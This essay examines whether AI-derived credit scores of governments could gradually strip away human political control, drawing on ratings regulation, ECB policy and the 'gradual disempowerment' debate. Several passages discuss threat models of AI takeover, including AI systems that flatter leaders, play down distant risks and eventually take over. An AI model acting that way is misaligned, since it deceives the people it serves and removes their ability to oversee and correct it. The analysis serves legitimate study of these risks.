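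In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three because people would never learn about the options they had lost. Bond market pressure resembles it but is easier to see. Lenders have no vote in parliament, and a government can still choose a budget that scores badly if it accepts higher borrowing costs. The pressure becomes much more like agenda control if officials drop low-scoring options before ministers see them, because ministers then choose freely from a list that officials have already shortened.

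In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This alone doesn't show that AI has taken over. Under an absolute monarch, that coalition is one human, and in a committee that requires unanimity, it is every member. Whether AI has taken over depends on who belongs to the coalition and whether the same members decide everything.

Moon and Boudreaux assume that an observer can find out which groups are decisive, which is easy for a committee with written rules and much harder for a bond market. They show with their model that a loss of human control can be defined and tracked, but they don't estimate how fast it would happen or establish that it has begun.

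Boudreaux also suggests watching how often people override an AI system's recommendations. A falling rate could mean that people are exercising less judgement, or only that the advice has improved. Auditors could help distinguish the two by planting some recommendations they know to be wrong. A ministry that caught most of the planted errors would still be exercising judgement, even if it rarely overrode the real advice.

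### What happens to judgement that nobody uses

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, specifies when humans would lose control. He imagines governments after the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He expects AGI to set off a chain of effects.

1. AI systems that compete for attention fill the news with visible crises, and governments neglect slower dangers.
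2. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive next to a machine, so institutions delegate more decisions.
3. Officials who no longer make those decisions lose the skill, and experts leave.
4. Rebuilding the expertise would cost more than using the machine, so no institution does it.
5. The values that people built into the systems at the start stay there after people's own values have changed.

Elections continue, and representatives approve what the AI systems recommend. The third and fourth links depend on an equation for human capacity, meaning the ability of institutions to challenge and change those recommendations.

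> next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

An institution that delegates everything and never uses its own judgement loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year. It has about 16% left after ten years and 2% after twenty. One that delegates half its decisions and keeps practising loses 4% a year and still has 44% after twenty years. At these rates, Sahoo estimates that the point of no return is 15 to 20 years away. Faster or slower loss moves it to between 8 and 50 years, but he concludes that the endpoint is the same in every case.

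The endpoint is the same because the equation has no term for rebuilding. Capacity can never rise, so any steady loss eventually takes it below any threshold. Suppose the institution also hired and trained enough people each year to restore a tenth of its missing capacity. Even with complete delegation, capacity would stop falling at about 37%. Whether that was enough would depend on the threshold, so the loss would no longer be inevitable. The claim that it is inevitable therefore depends on Sahoo's argument that institutions won't pay for the training, which is plausible, rather than on the equation.

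His evidence for the rates is also weak. One of his sources for the fading of unused skills is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, a 2009 paper by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues. To test the mechanism, he reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so the shares can't be right. Even correct figures would show only that Congress had changed its priorities, not that officials had forgotten how to plan.

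The chain also fits poorly with market discipline. Sahoo worries about governments that focus on the immediate crisis, whereas a lender who asks about debt in ten years pushes them to plan further ahead. But lenders might also worsen the neglect of prevention, because rating agencies reward spending that a government can cut quickly, and flood defences and research budgets are easier to cut than pensions.

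A theoretical model by economists at MIT gives a better reason to expect judgement to decay. When people learn things for themselves, they also add to what everyone knows. An AI system that gives each person a good answer removes the reason to learn, and the shared stock of knowledge shrinks. Moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off on balance, but very accurate AI can leave them worse off because hardly anyone keeps learning, and past a certain point shared knowledge may not recover. In a finance ministry, the most accurate score could therefore damage independent judgement more than a mediocre one, whose mistakes would give economists a reason to keep doing their own analysis. Because the result is theoretical, it shows that accurate advice can have this effect, not that it usually does.

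### From an expensive choice to a permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence on AI isn't enough. A society might have very little influence today but a good chance of recovering it, or plenty of influence but a high risk of losing it for good.

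Greece met the first condition for a while but not the second. In July 2015 its government had almost no discretion over its budget. By the time it regained investment grade in 2023, it had been borrowing from private investors for years. High borrowing costs did not make the loss of control permanent, although the recovery was slow and painful, and Greek voters may reasonably feel that they never got back what they lost.

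Prices can also change quickly. Spreads fell steeply in 2012 after the ECB made a promise, before it had bought any bonds under its new programme. A penalty that depends on investors' expectations can end when those expectations change, so it can't make a loss of human control permanent unless something else prevents recovery.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of control to AI might be irreversible. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from thousands of institutions would be slow and expensive. Credit ratings provide good evidence that removal would be slow, since mandates that name the rating agencies can go unreviewed for decades. They provide little evidence that people would lose their skills, because investors kept their analysts. Ratings also can't show whether AI systems would agree to give power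 back, because a rating is not an agent that could refuse.

Lost skills would matter most if they disappeared far beyond the finance ministry. A ministry that had dismissed its economists could hire others from universities, banks or abroad, unless those places had stopped training people too. For skills to be lost, officials would also have to defer to the score for years at a stretch, which bond markets haven't usually demanded. In a collection of short comments by DeLong (2025) and other economists, one contributor expects such pressure to be occasional rather than persistent, even in smaller countries. Ministers make their own decisions in the long gaps between crises, but a score that put a price on every bill would keep them under pressure then too.

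The fifth step of the argument is therefore possible, but it doesn't follow from the fourth. Governments could comply with the score for decades and still keep people who can tell when it is wrong. If a whole society did stop training such people, it would most likely be because AI gave better answers in every field, which could happen even in a country with no debt. Borrowing costs would add to the pressure and discourage governments from testing the score by occasionally ignoring it.

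### Would people with AI advisers let it happen?

Davidson's main objection concerns who would end up with the power. Suppose AI does nearly all the work and is aligned, meaning that it does what the people it serves want. The income from that work then goes to the humans who own the companies. If AI systems earned wages of their own, governments could tax them. Most people might lose their influence, but the owners and the politicians would keep theirs. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. (The figure comes from rough notes that he wrote over a couple of days.)

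Kulveit answered in the comments that someone can hold formal power without real power. Britain's tax authority still works in the king's name, but the king has very little say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. A finance ministry's AI system might likewise serve the ministry as an institution, while the minister approves whatever it proposes. Another commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their powers slowly and unnoticed. One king was executed and another deposed, and their successors learned that resisting limits on their power was dangerous. The monarchy is therefore a poor example of a quiet loss of power, but it does show that a title can outlast the power it once carried.

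Some critics go further than Davidson and argue that powerful people would protect themselves without needing to cooperate. Before changing how a company or a government worked, they would ask their own AI systems whether the change would make them lose control, and reject it if so. Shareholders and board members would vote against such changes out of self-interest.

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that competition would remove any group that kept humans in charge. Suppose two rival groups have equally good AI systems. One tells its system to gain as much power as possible, and the other tells its system to do the same but only in ways that keep humans in charge. The first system has more options, so the first group wins, and its humans are no longer in control. Critics answer that the second system could compete just as hard and let humans decide what to do with the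 winnings, which would put it at almost no disadvantage. The critics are right if people can trust the system to hand the winnings over. If people have to keep checking, that takes time and resources every year, and the less careful group gains on them.

The reply about competition is weaker for governments than for companies. A firm with higher costs than its rivals can go bankrupt within a year, but a country that pays an extra 0.5% of GDP in interest for the budget its voters prefer survives and is only slightly poorer. Its leaders can lose their jobs, but complying with the markets does not protect them. In 2011, voters in Ireland, Portugal and Spain removed governments that had cut spending under market pressure, and the new governments continued the cuts. This supports Streeck's view more than it supports the idea that competition weeds out leaders who refuse.

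Asking an AI system for a warning also works only if the system answers candidly and the leader wants a candid answer. Davidson made the strongest argument he could against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his story, people prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. Companies stop offering blunt ones, and each country adopts beliefs that justify its own race for advantage. Another of Kulveit's co-authors suggested in the comments that some leaders would understand the warning and go ahead anyway, in exchange for a century of wealth and power before their AI took over. Politicians already leave debts to their successors, so this isn't far-fetched.

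Davidson also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, and that they will understand it better once it has started. Bond yields support his argument, because newspapers report them daily and a government knows when its borrowing costs rise. But it is much harder to notice the options that officials stop proposing. The process might also take only a few years, even if it happens in many small steps.

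### Creditors, owners or the AI itself

A government that loses discretion to an AI-derived score could be losing it to three quite different parties.

| Who gains | What they would control | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creditors | Whether and at what price a government can borrow | Governments protect debt payments and cut what voters value more |
| The owners of the scoring system | What the score measures and how much each part counts | Scores change when the owners' interests change |
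| The AI itself | Goals that neither investors nor owners chose | Nobody can explain or correct the score, and everyone acts on it anyway |

Creditors gain in the simplest case. If a government changes its policy to improve its score, its bonds become safer. If it refuses and the score is wrong, lenders collect extra interest for a risk that doesn't exist. People still have control in this case, but they are creditors rather than elected officials.

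However, creditors may have less power than they seem to. Mandates already force some fund managers to sell against their own analysts' advice. If every large investor had to follow the same AI-derived score, lenders would be carrying out a decision they had not made. The power would belong to whoever could change the score. An AI company that owned it could, for example, mark down countries that planned to tax AI companies. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but the World Bank's staff did alter China's figures when the Bank's leadership wanted China's support. A podcast episode by Qureshi describes how control could narrow further, first to the organisations with the best AI systems. It could then narrow to a few people at the top of each, once AI has replaced the employees who might have refused an order.

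Some definitions would not count this as human disempowerment, since humans would hold all the power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a measure that would. Adding one all-powerful person to a population leaves the measure's total unchanged, while moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises it. By that standard, taking influence from millions of voters and giving it to a few owners is a loss for humanity even if the AI does exactly what the owners want. Voters might see little practical difference between control by a few owners and control by a machine, but they would have a much better chance of regaining influence from the owners, who are identifiable and subject to laws. Other people can tax them, sue them or vote to break up their companies.

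The third possibility requires much more than an influential score. The AI would have to favour an outcome that no investor or owner had asked for, and investors and owners would have to keep using it because they couldn't tell or couldn't afford to stop. This could happen without the AI having goals of its own. If developers kept retraining a system on its own effects, it could settle on forecasts that looked accurate and steered every government towards the same policies, without anybody having chosen them. Credit ratings have never come close to this, because analysts write the methods, committees vote on the grades, and a critic can find out why Serbia was downgraded.

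## Which safeguards have kept room for political choice, and would they work for AI scores?

Regulators have been trying to reduce reliance on credit ratings since the 2008 crash. Deleting ratings from laws has barely changed how private investors use them. Central bank support has done much more to help governments in trouble, but officials attached conditions to it. Regulators could adapt most of these remedies to AI-derived scores, though one may push investors towards such scores.

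### Taking ratings out of the rules

The effort began with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the large economies. Its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) called on authorities to remove credit rating agency (CRA) ratings from laws and regulations wherever they could find a safe replacement. It also called on banks and investors to assess borrowers themselves, and on central banks to make their own judgements about which bonds to accept.

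The FSB wanted to prevent waves of forced selling after a downgrade. It suggested that supervisors cap the share of a bank's portfolio that relies only on agency ratings, or require extra capital for investments the bank hasn't assessed.

According to the FSB (2010), official rules also gradually reduced investors' own ability to assess credit risk by giving ratings a "seal of approval". This partly supports the fifth step of the argument, that people who follow a score lose the ability to judge it. But the FSB offered no figures, and it was writing soon after investors had lost heavily on mortgage bonds that few of them had analysed. Its claim probably applies more to complicated securities and small institutions than to big funds' knowledge of government debt.

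The United States turned the idea into law in 2010 with Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank financial reform act. UNSW's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* explains that the section required every federal agency to remove references to ratings from its regulations and choose another standard of creditworthiness. De Pascalis (2016), in *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors’ over-reliance*, found that the difficulty of agreeing on an alternative did much to shape what the agencies produced.

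According to Euromoney's *Regulators move in on hardwiring*, one bank regulator let banks keep using ratings as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, and also allowed internal systems and analysis from outside companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was still removing ratings from its rules in June 2023. Lizarraga (2023), then an SEC commissioner, explained that one set of rules replaced them with a standard based on credit risk models. A law meant to reduce reliance on ratings had therefore led the SEC to give official status to scores calculated by computers.

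Other authorities moved less. The internationally agreed rules on bank capital still use ratings to measure risk, as the law firm Chapman and Cutler notes. The EU aimed to delete ratings from its financial regulation by January 2020 if it could find alternatives, but its bank rules still use them. The large exception is that banks need no capital against bonds that EU governments issue in their own currency, whatever the rating. A downgrade therefore doesn't make those bonds more expensive for banks to hold, although the exception also lets banks build up large holdings of their own government's debt.

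The ECB belongs to the FSB but still uses ratings to decide which government bonds banks can pledge as collateral. Orphanides urged the ECB to stop doing so as part of a review due to finish in spring 2024, according to MNI's *End Credit Ratings For ECB Bond Buys*. The ECB kept the rule despite his advice.

### What bond funds did instead

Private investors were free to keep using ratings, and a growing share of bond funds did. Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2024), in *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets*, searched funds' published investment policies for agencies' names, letter grades and terms such as "investment grade". The share of American bond funds using at least one of these rose from 90.0% in 2010 to 94.4% in 2020. The share of European funds doing so rose from 46.8% in 2012 to 65.8% in 2021. Individual funds also added references over time,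 so new funds cannot explain the whole increase.

Funds that refer to ratings may not apply them strictly, and some mandates let a manager keep, say, 10% of the fund in bonds outside the target range. The American sample also left out funds that buy only US government securities. But managers seem to take the limits seriously, since corporate bond funds with investment-grade mandates kept 96% of their assets in that range. Straying can be costly, as when the investment firm Schwab paid $119 million to settle a lawsuit from investors who accused one of its funds of departing from its stated policies.

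Baghai and colleagues suggest three reasons why ratings became more widely used after the 2008 crisis. Ratings may still work well for ordinary bonds, which caused few of the losses. Funds also compete for clients, and a clear limit on risk is easy to promise. Finally, everyone already understands the grades, so a fund that used something else would be harder to compare with its rivals.

Mollengarden argues in the *Yale Law & Policy Review* that section 939A never matched the problem it was meant to solve. Congress worried that investors trusted ratings too much, but it responded by removing references to ratings from government rules, which could only help with investors who used ratings because a regulator required them to.

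### Keeping AI-derived scores out of mandates

Few if any investment mandates refer to AI-derived scores yet, so regulators could act before their use becomes a convention. That should be easier than replacing a convention that thousands of contracts already share. A rule could prohibit funds from automatically selling a government's bonds when an AI-derived score falls, and require a named manager to review the case first. Managers could still sell, but they would not all do so at the same time.

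Article 5a of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) requires banks, insurers, funds and pension schemes to assess credit risk themselves and forbids them to "solely or mechanistically rely on credit ratings". Lawmakers could extend this rule to any outside score, including AI-derived ones.

Defining an investor's own assessment is harder. A fund that stopped using Moody's and asked an AI system to assess Italy's credit might satisfy the rule, and its supervisor might even approve. If twenty funds did this using the same underlying model, they would have replaced a published rating with a shared opinion that outsiders could not see. The usual remedy for excessive reliance on ratings could therefore increase reliance on AI. Supervisors would have to ask funds which model they used and when their staff had disagreed with it in making decisions.

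### Limits on what agencies may publish

The EU passed its 2013 regulation after the worst of the Eurozone crisis, partly to make sovereign ratings less disruptive. At the end of each December, an agency must publish the dates of its sovereign ratings for the next 12 months. The dates must be Fridays, and agencies publish after European markets close, so investors have a weekend to read the reasons. An agency can set no more than three dates a year for ratings that a government did not request.

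An agency can depart from the calendar if its other legal duties require this and it explains why. S&P did so in October 2025, when it downgraded France about six weeks before the scheduled review. A fixed date can also make investors worry in advance, as they did in 2016 while Portugal waited for DBRS's decision. The calendar probably prevents some panicked trading, but it doesn't affect the grade or the rules that depend on the grade.

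The regulation also bars agencies from including "policy recommendations, prescriptions or guidelines" to governments in sovereign ratings or rating outlooks (amended Annex I, Section D, Part III, point 4). The same point allows an agency to treat national policies as one element of a rating and to explain how they affect it.

The ban on policy advice still leaves agencies plenty of room to influence governments. Fitch may not advise Finland to tighten its budget, but it may list a failure to tighten as a possible cause of a downgrade. The two would mean almost the same to a finance minister. The ban is more useful against detailed advice, such as which benefit to cut, because an agency that warns about the size of the deficit leaves that choice to the government.

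A ban on advice would achieve even less for an AI-derived score, because scoring two versions of a budget in effect recommends the one with the better score. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to ban the scoring of bills that parliament has not yet passed. That would deprive voters of information they might want, and anyone could get around the ban by asking a chatbot.

The regulation's rules on disclosure are more promising.

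| Rule for sovereign ratings | What a government gains | The same rule for an AI-derived score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A full working day's notice, with the main reasons | Time to correct factual errors | Practical for a weekly score, but not for one that changes every hour |
| A public report giving the weight of each factor behind a change | A target for criticism | A language model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't match how it produced the score |
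| A month of public comment on major changes of method | A chance to object in advance | The owner would have to keep the old version running while people tested the new one |
| Publication of errors that affected a rating | Proof for investors that the grade was wrong | Feasible if the owner records the model version, question and data behind every score |

Investors and issuers can also claim damages if an agency breaks the rules deliberately or through gross negligence and the breach affects a rating. With an AI-derived score, a claimant would struggle to prove gross negligence if even the developer could not explain the error.

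The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, checks that rating agencies test their methods against past results, but it has no power to judge whether a method or a rating is appropriate. This limit protects agencies from political interference. For AI scores, a test against past results could miss the most worrying failure, a forecast of default that comes true because investors acted on it. A government would learn more from rerunning the system with one figure changed than from reading a written account of the method.

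### Does EU law cover AI-derived scores of governments?

The 2013 regulation distinguishes a credit rating from a "credit score", which comes only from a statistical system or model, without substantial extra input from an analyst. The original 2009 regulation exempts credit scores that relate to consumer, commercial or industrial obligations. Government bonds don't clearly belong to any of those categories, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exemption covers a public, fully automated score of a government's creditworthiness. The 2009 regulation also exempts ratings that one client orders for private use. A score that a fund produces for itself, or a score of something other than creditworthiness, would fall outside the rules.

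The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap, because it gives a finance ministry no right to see, correct or challenge a score of its budget. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that assess the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning individuals rather than governments or companies. Its ban on social scoring covers systems that score people on their behaviour or personal characteristics in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Developers of large general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks.

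An agency registered in the EU that automated its ratings would therefore face much stricter rules than a technology company selling a similar score under another name. That gives companies a reason to avoid calling their product a rating.

### Rival agencies and rival models

More competition among rating agencies can protect governments when an official rule counts only their best rating, as the ECB's did for Portugal in 2016. The ECB accepted Scope Ratings in 2023, adding another agency whose grade can help a government under this rule but can't hurt it. The drawback is that one small company may decide whether a country keeps its access to the ECB.

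African governments have pursued competition for a different reason, having long accused the big agencies of treating their economies unfairly. The agencies reject the charge of systemic bias, according to allAfrica's *African Union Launches First Regional Credit Rating Agency* (2026). allAfrica's *Africa's New Credit Agency* (2026) reports that the African Union gave one of its bodies a mandate to work on ratings in 2017, and that by 2019 African institutions were studying whether to create an agency. The Africa Credit Rating Agency opened in Mauritius on 7 October 2026.

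The Africa Credit Rating Agency is a private company that has to fund itself, and governments cannot own shares in it, according to Xinhua's *AU-mandated Africa Credit Rating Agency officially launched in Mauritius* (2026). This should help ease the suspicion that an agency backed by the African Union will rate African governments too generously. The three big agencies rate only 32 African states, so the new one might make the most difference in the other 23, where investors have no established rating to consult.

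At the launch of the African credit rating agency, the African Union Commission's chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, warned that the agency alone would not greatly reduce borrowing costs, according to the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Africa launches credit rating agency to address financing challenges* (2026). Hanan Morsy, a senior official at the UN commission, cited an estimate that Africa pays about $75 billion a year in excess interest. That seems high, because the African Union puts the continent's entire external debt service at $163 billion in 2024, and debt service normally includes repayments as well as interest, though the estimate may also count domestic borrowing. The agency will need years of ratings before investors can compare its judgement with actual defaults, and most existing mandates will not mention it.

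AI-derived scores are much cheaper to create than a rating agency, so governments could soon have dozens to consult, but these could amount to only a few independent opinions because models often share mistakes. EU law bars anyone with 5% of one rating agency from holding 5% of another, to keep rivals separate. That rule would miss two unconnected companies that built their scores on the same model. Detecting the overlap would require the companies to disclose which model they used and where their data came from.

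A rule that uses a country's best rating would also be undermined if scores were cheap enough to produce in large numbers. Suppose several models estimate a country's creditworthiness, and their errors are random, unrelated and typically about one notch. On average, the highest of five scores would be about 1.2 notches too generous, and the highest of ten about 1.5. If the models tended to make the same errors, the highest score would be less inflated, but the extra models would also protect the country less from a shared mistake. Using the middle score would avoid the inflation, but a government could no longer rely on a single favourable score, as Portugal did with its DBRS rating.

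### When officials replace investors

Central banks can protect a government more directly by buying its bonds. *The Transmission Protection Instrument* (ECB, 2022) describes a programme for spreads that widen without good reason, with no limit on purchases set in advance. The ECB considers four criteria when judging whether a country is eligible.

1. The government follows the EU's budget rules. A government under the procedure for excessive deficits can still qualify if the EU has not found that it failed to take effective action.
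2. It has no severe economic imbalances, or has not failed to take the corrective action that the EU recommended.
3. Its debt is sustainable, according to the ECB's own analysis and those of institutions such as the European Commission and the IMF.
4. It keeps its commitments under the EU's recovery fund and follows the Commission's budget recommendations.

France could probably have met the first criterion in the summer of 2026, because the Commission had put the country's deficit procedure on hold. That June, France was one of ten countries under the procedure, and the Commission was satisfied enough with nine of them to take no further step, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*. The Commission still saw a risk that French spending would grow by 1.4% in 2026 instead of the permitted 1.2%.

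The permitted rate for 2027 is also 1.2% (European Commission, 2026). It applies to "net" spending, which excludes interest and subtracts revenue from new tax measures. A French government could therefore spend more on pensions if it raised taxes to pay for them. This limit resembles the narrow discipline that Mosley found among investors in rich countries, because it restricts total net spending but lets voters decide what makes it up. The fourth criterion can restrict policy more closely, since a country's recovery plan may include promises about pensions or labour law.

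The Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, points out that the programme gives the Commission and the governments in the EU's Council more leverage over a country that breaks the rules, because a government that loses their approval could also lose the ECB's protection. Discipline then comes partly from officials, who publish their criteria and have to give reasons, whereas investors can sell without explaining why. But French voters cannot remove the ECB's Governing Council or other countries' ministers.

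The ECB has kept a good deal of freedom. Officials told MNI that the criteria are only an "input" into its decision, that a simple majority of the Governing Council can start the purchases, and that a country in trouble because of irresponsible budgets would not qualify. When French politics unsettled investors, Canepa and Koranyi reported that Lagarde showed no hurry to step in and stressed respect for the budget rules. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, said the ECB would use the programme only for monetary policy reasons (Bentzien (2026), in *EZB/Nagel*).

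The economist Robin Brooks doesn't believe the conditions would hold. In *How the ECB Will Help France*, Brooks (2026) argues that the ECB sees any government's default as a threat to itself, and would invent another programme if it could not use this one for France. That is plausible for a country of France's size, and the ECB has replaced its conditions before. A small country could be less sure of an exception, in which case the conditions would constrain the governments that matter least to the euro's survival.

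A central bank could use the same method against an AI-derived score. Suppose a faulty score widens a country's spread from 100 to 180 basis points, and the central bank's economists think its debt and growth justify 120. The bank could treat the other 60 as unwarranted and buy bonds. But if its economists relied on a model trained on recent bond prices, the model's estimate of the justified spread might be close to 180, and the bank would see no reason to buy. The bank therefore needs a judgement that is independent of the market.

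### Rejecting a score in public

Governments can already publish a reply to any score they dislike. A legal right to do so would add little unless the score's owner had to display the reply beside the score and send it to everyone who used the score. Under a related rule, EU governments that don't follow an assessment by their national fiscal council are supposed to explain why in public. This leaves the decision with ministers and lets voters see both sides of the disagreement.

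We do not know whether lenders would charge less after reading a good reply. Kentucky's judges could reject a recommendation with two words because nobody was setting a price based on their reasons, but a finance ministry would have to persuade people with money at stake.

To write a persuasive reply, a ministry needs economists who can find the score's mistakes. They could make their own forecast before seeing the score, as radiologists can read a scan before seeing the AI's result. The ministry could then publish both forecasts and compare them with what happened a few years later. This would keep the economists in practice and provide evidence about when the score deserved trust.

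The cost would be small. If 200 economists cost €125,000 each, the total is €25 million a year. One extra basis point would eventually add the same amount to the yearly interest bill of a government with €250 billion of debt. Poorer countries would find it harder to recruit and keep these economists, and several countries might do better to share a team.

### Costly limits and evasion

Few of the stronger safeguards would require giving up so little. Kulveit and colleagues consider legal limits on AI, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and warn that "the more value they sacrifice, the greater the incentive to circumvent them". A company might delegate decisions to AI even if the law required human oversight. The researchers expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

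The history of ratings supports a milder version of this warning. American bond funds could keep using ratings without breaking section 939A, because the law didn't cover their private contracts. A ban that covered those contracts would have forced funds to give up a convenient standard, and they would have looked for a substitute. If an AI-derived score predicted defaults better than people could, a fund that obeyed a ban on it would lose money to one that didn't. A manager could also appear to comply by approving every sale the system proposed.

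Kulveit and colleagues would combine limits with measures that strengthen human influence, including faster democratic processes and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They also suggest better forecasting tools, such as conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what would happen under each of several policies. Such a market might help voters compare two budgets, but lenders could also see its prices and might charge a government higher interest if it chose the budget with the worse forecast.

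International agreement would matter more for bond markets than for many other uses of AI. If France alone stopped its funds and banks from trading on AI-derived scores, its many foreign lenders could still do so.
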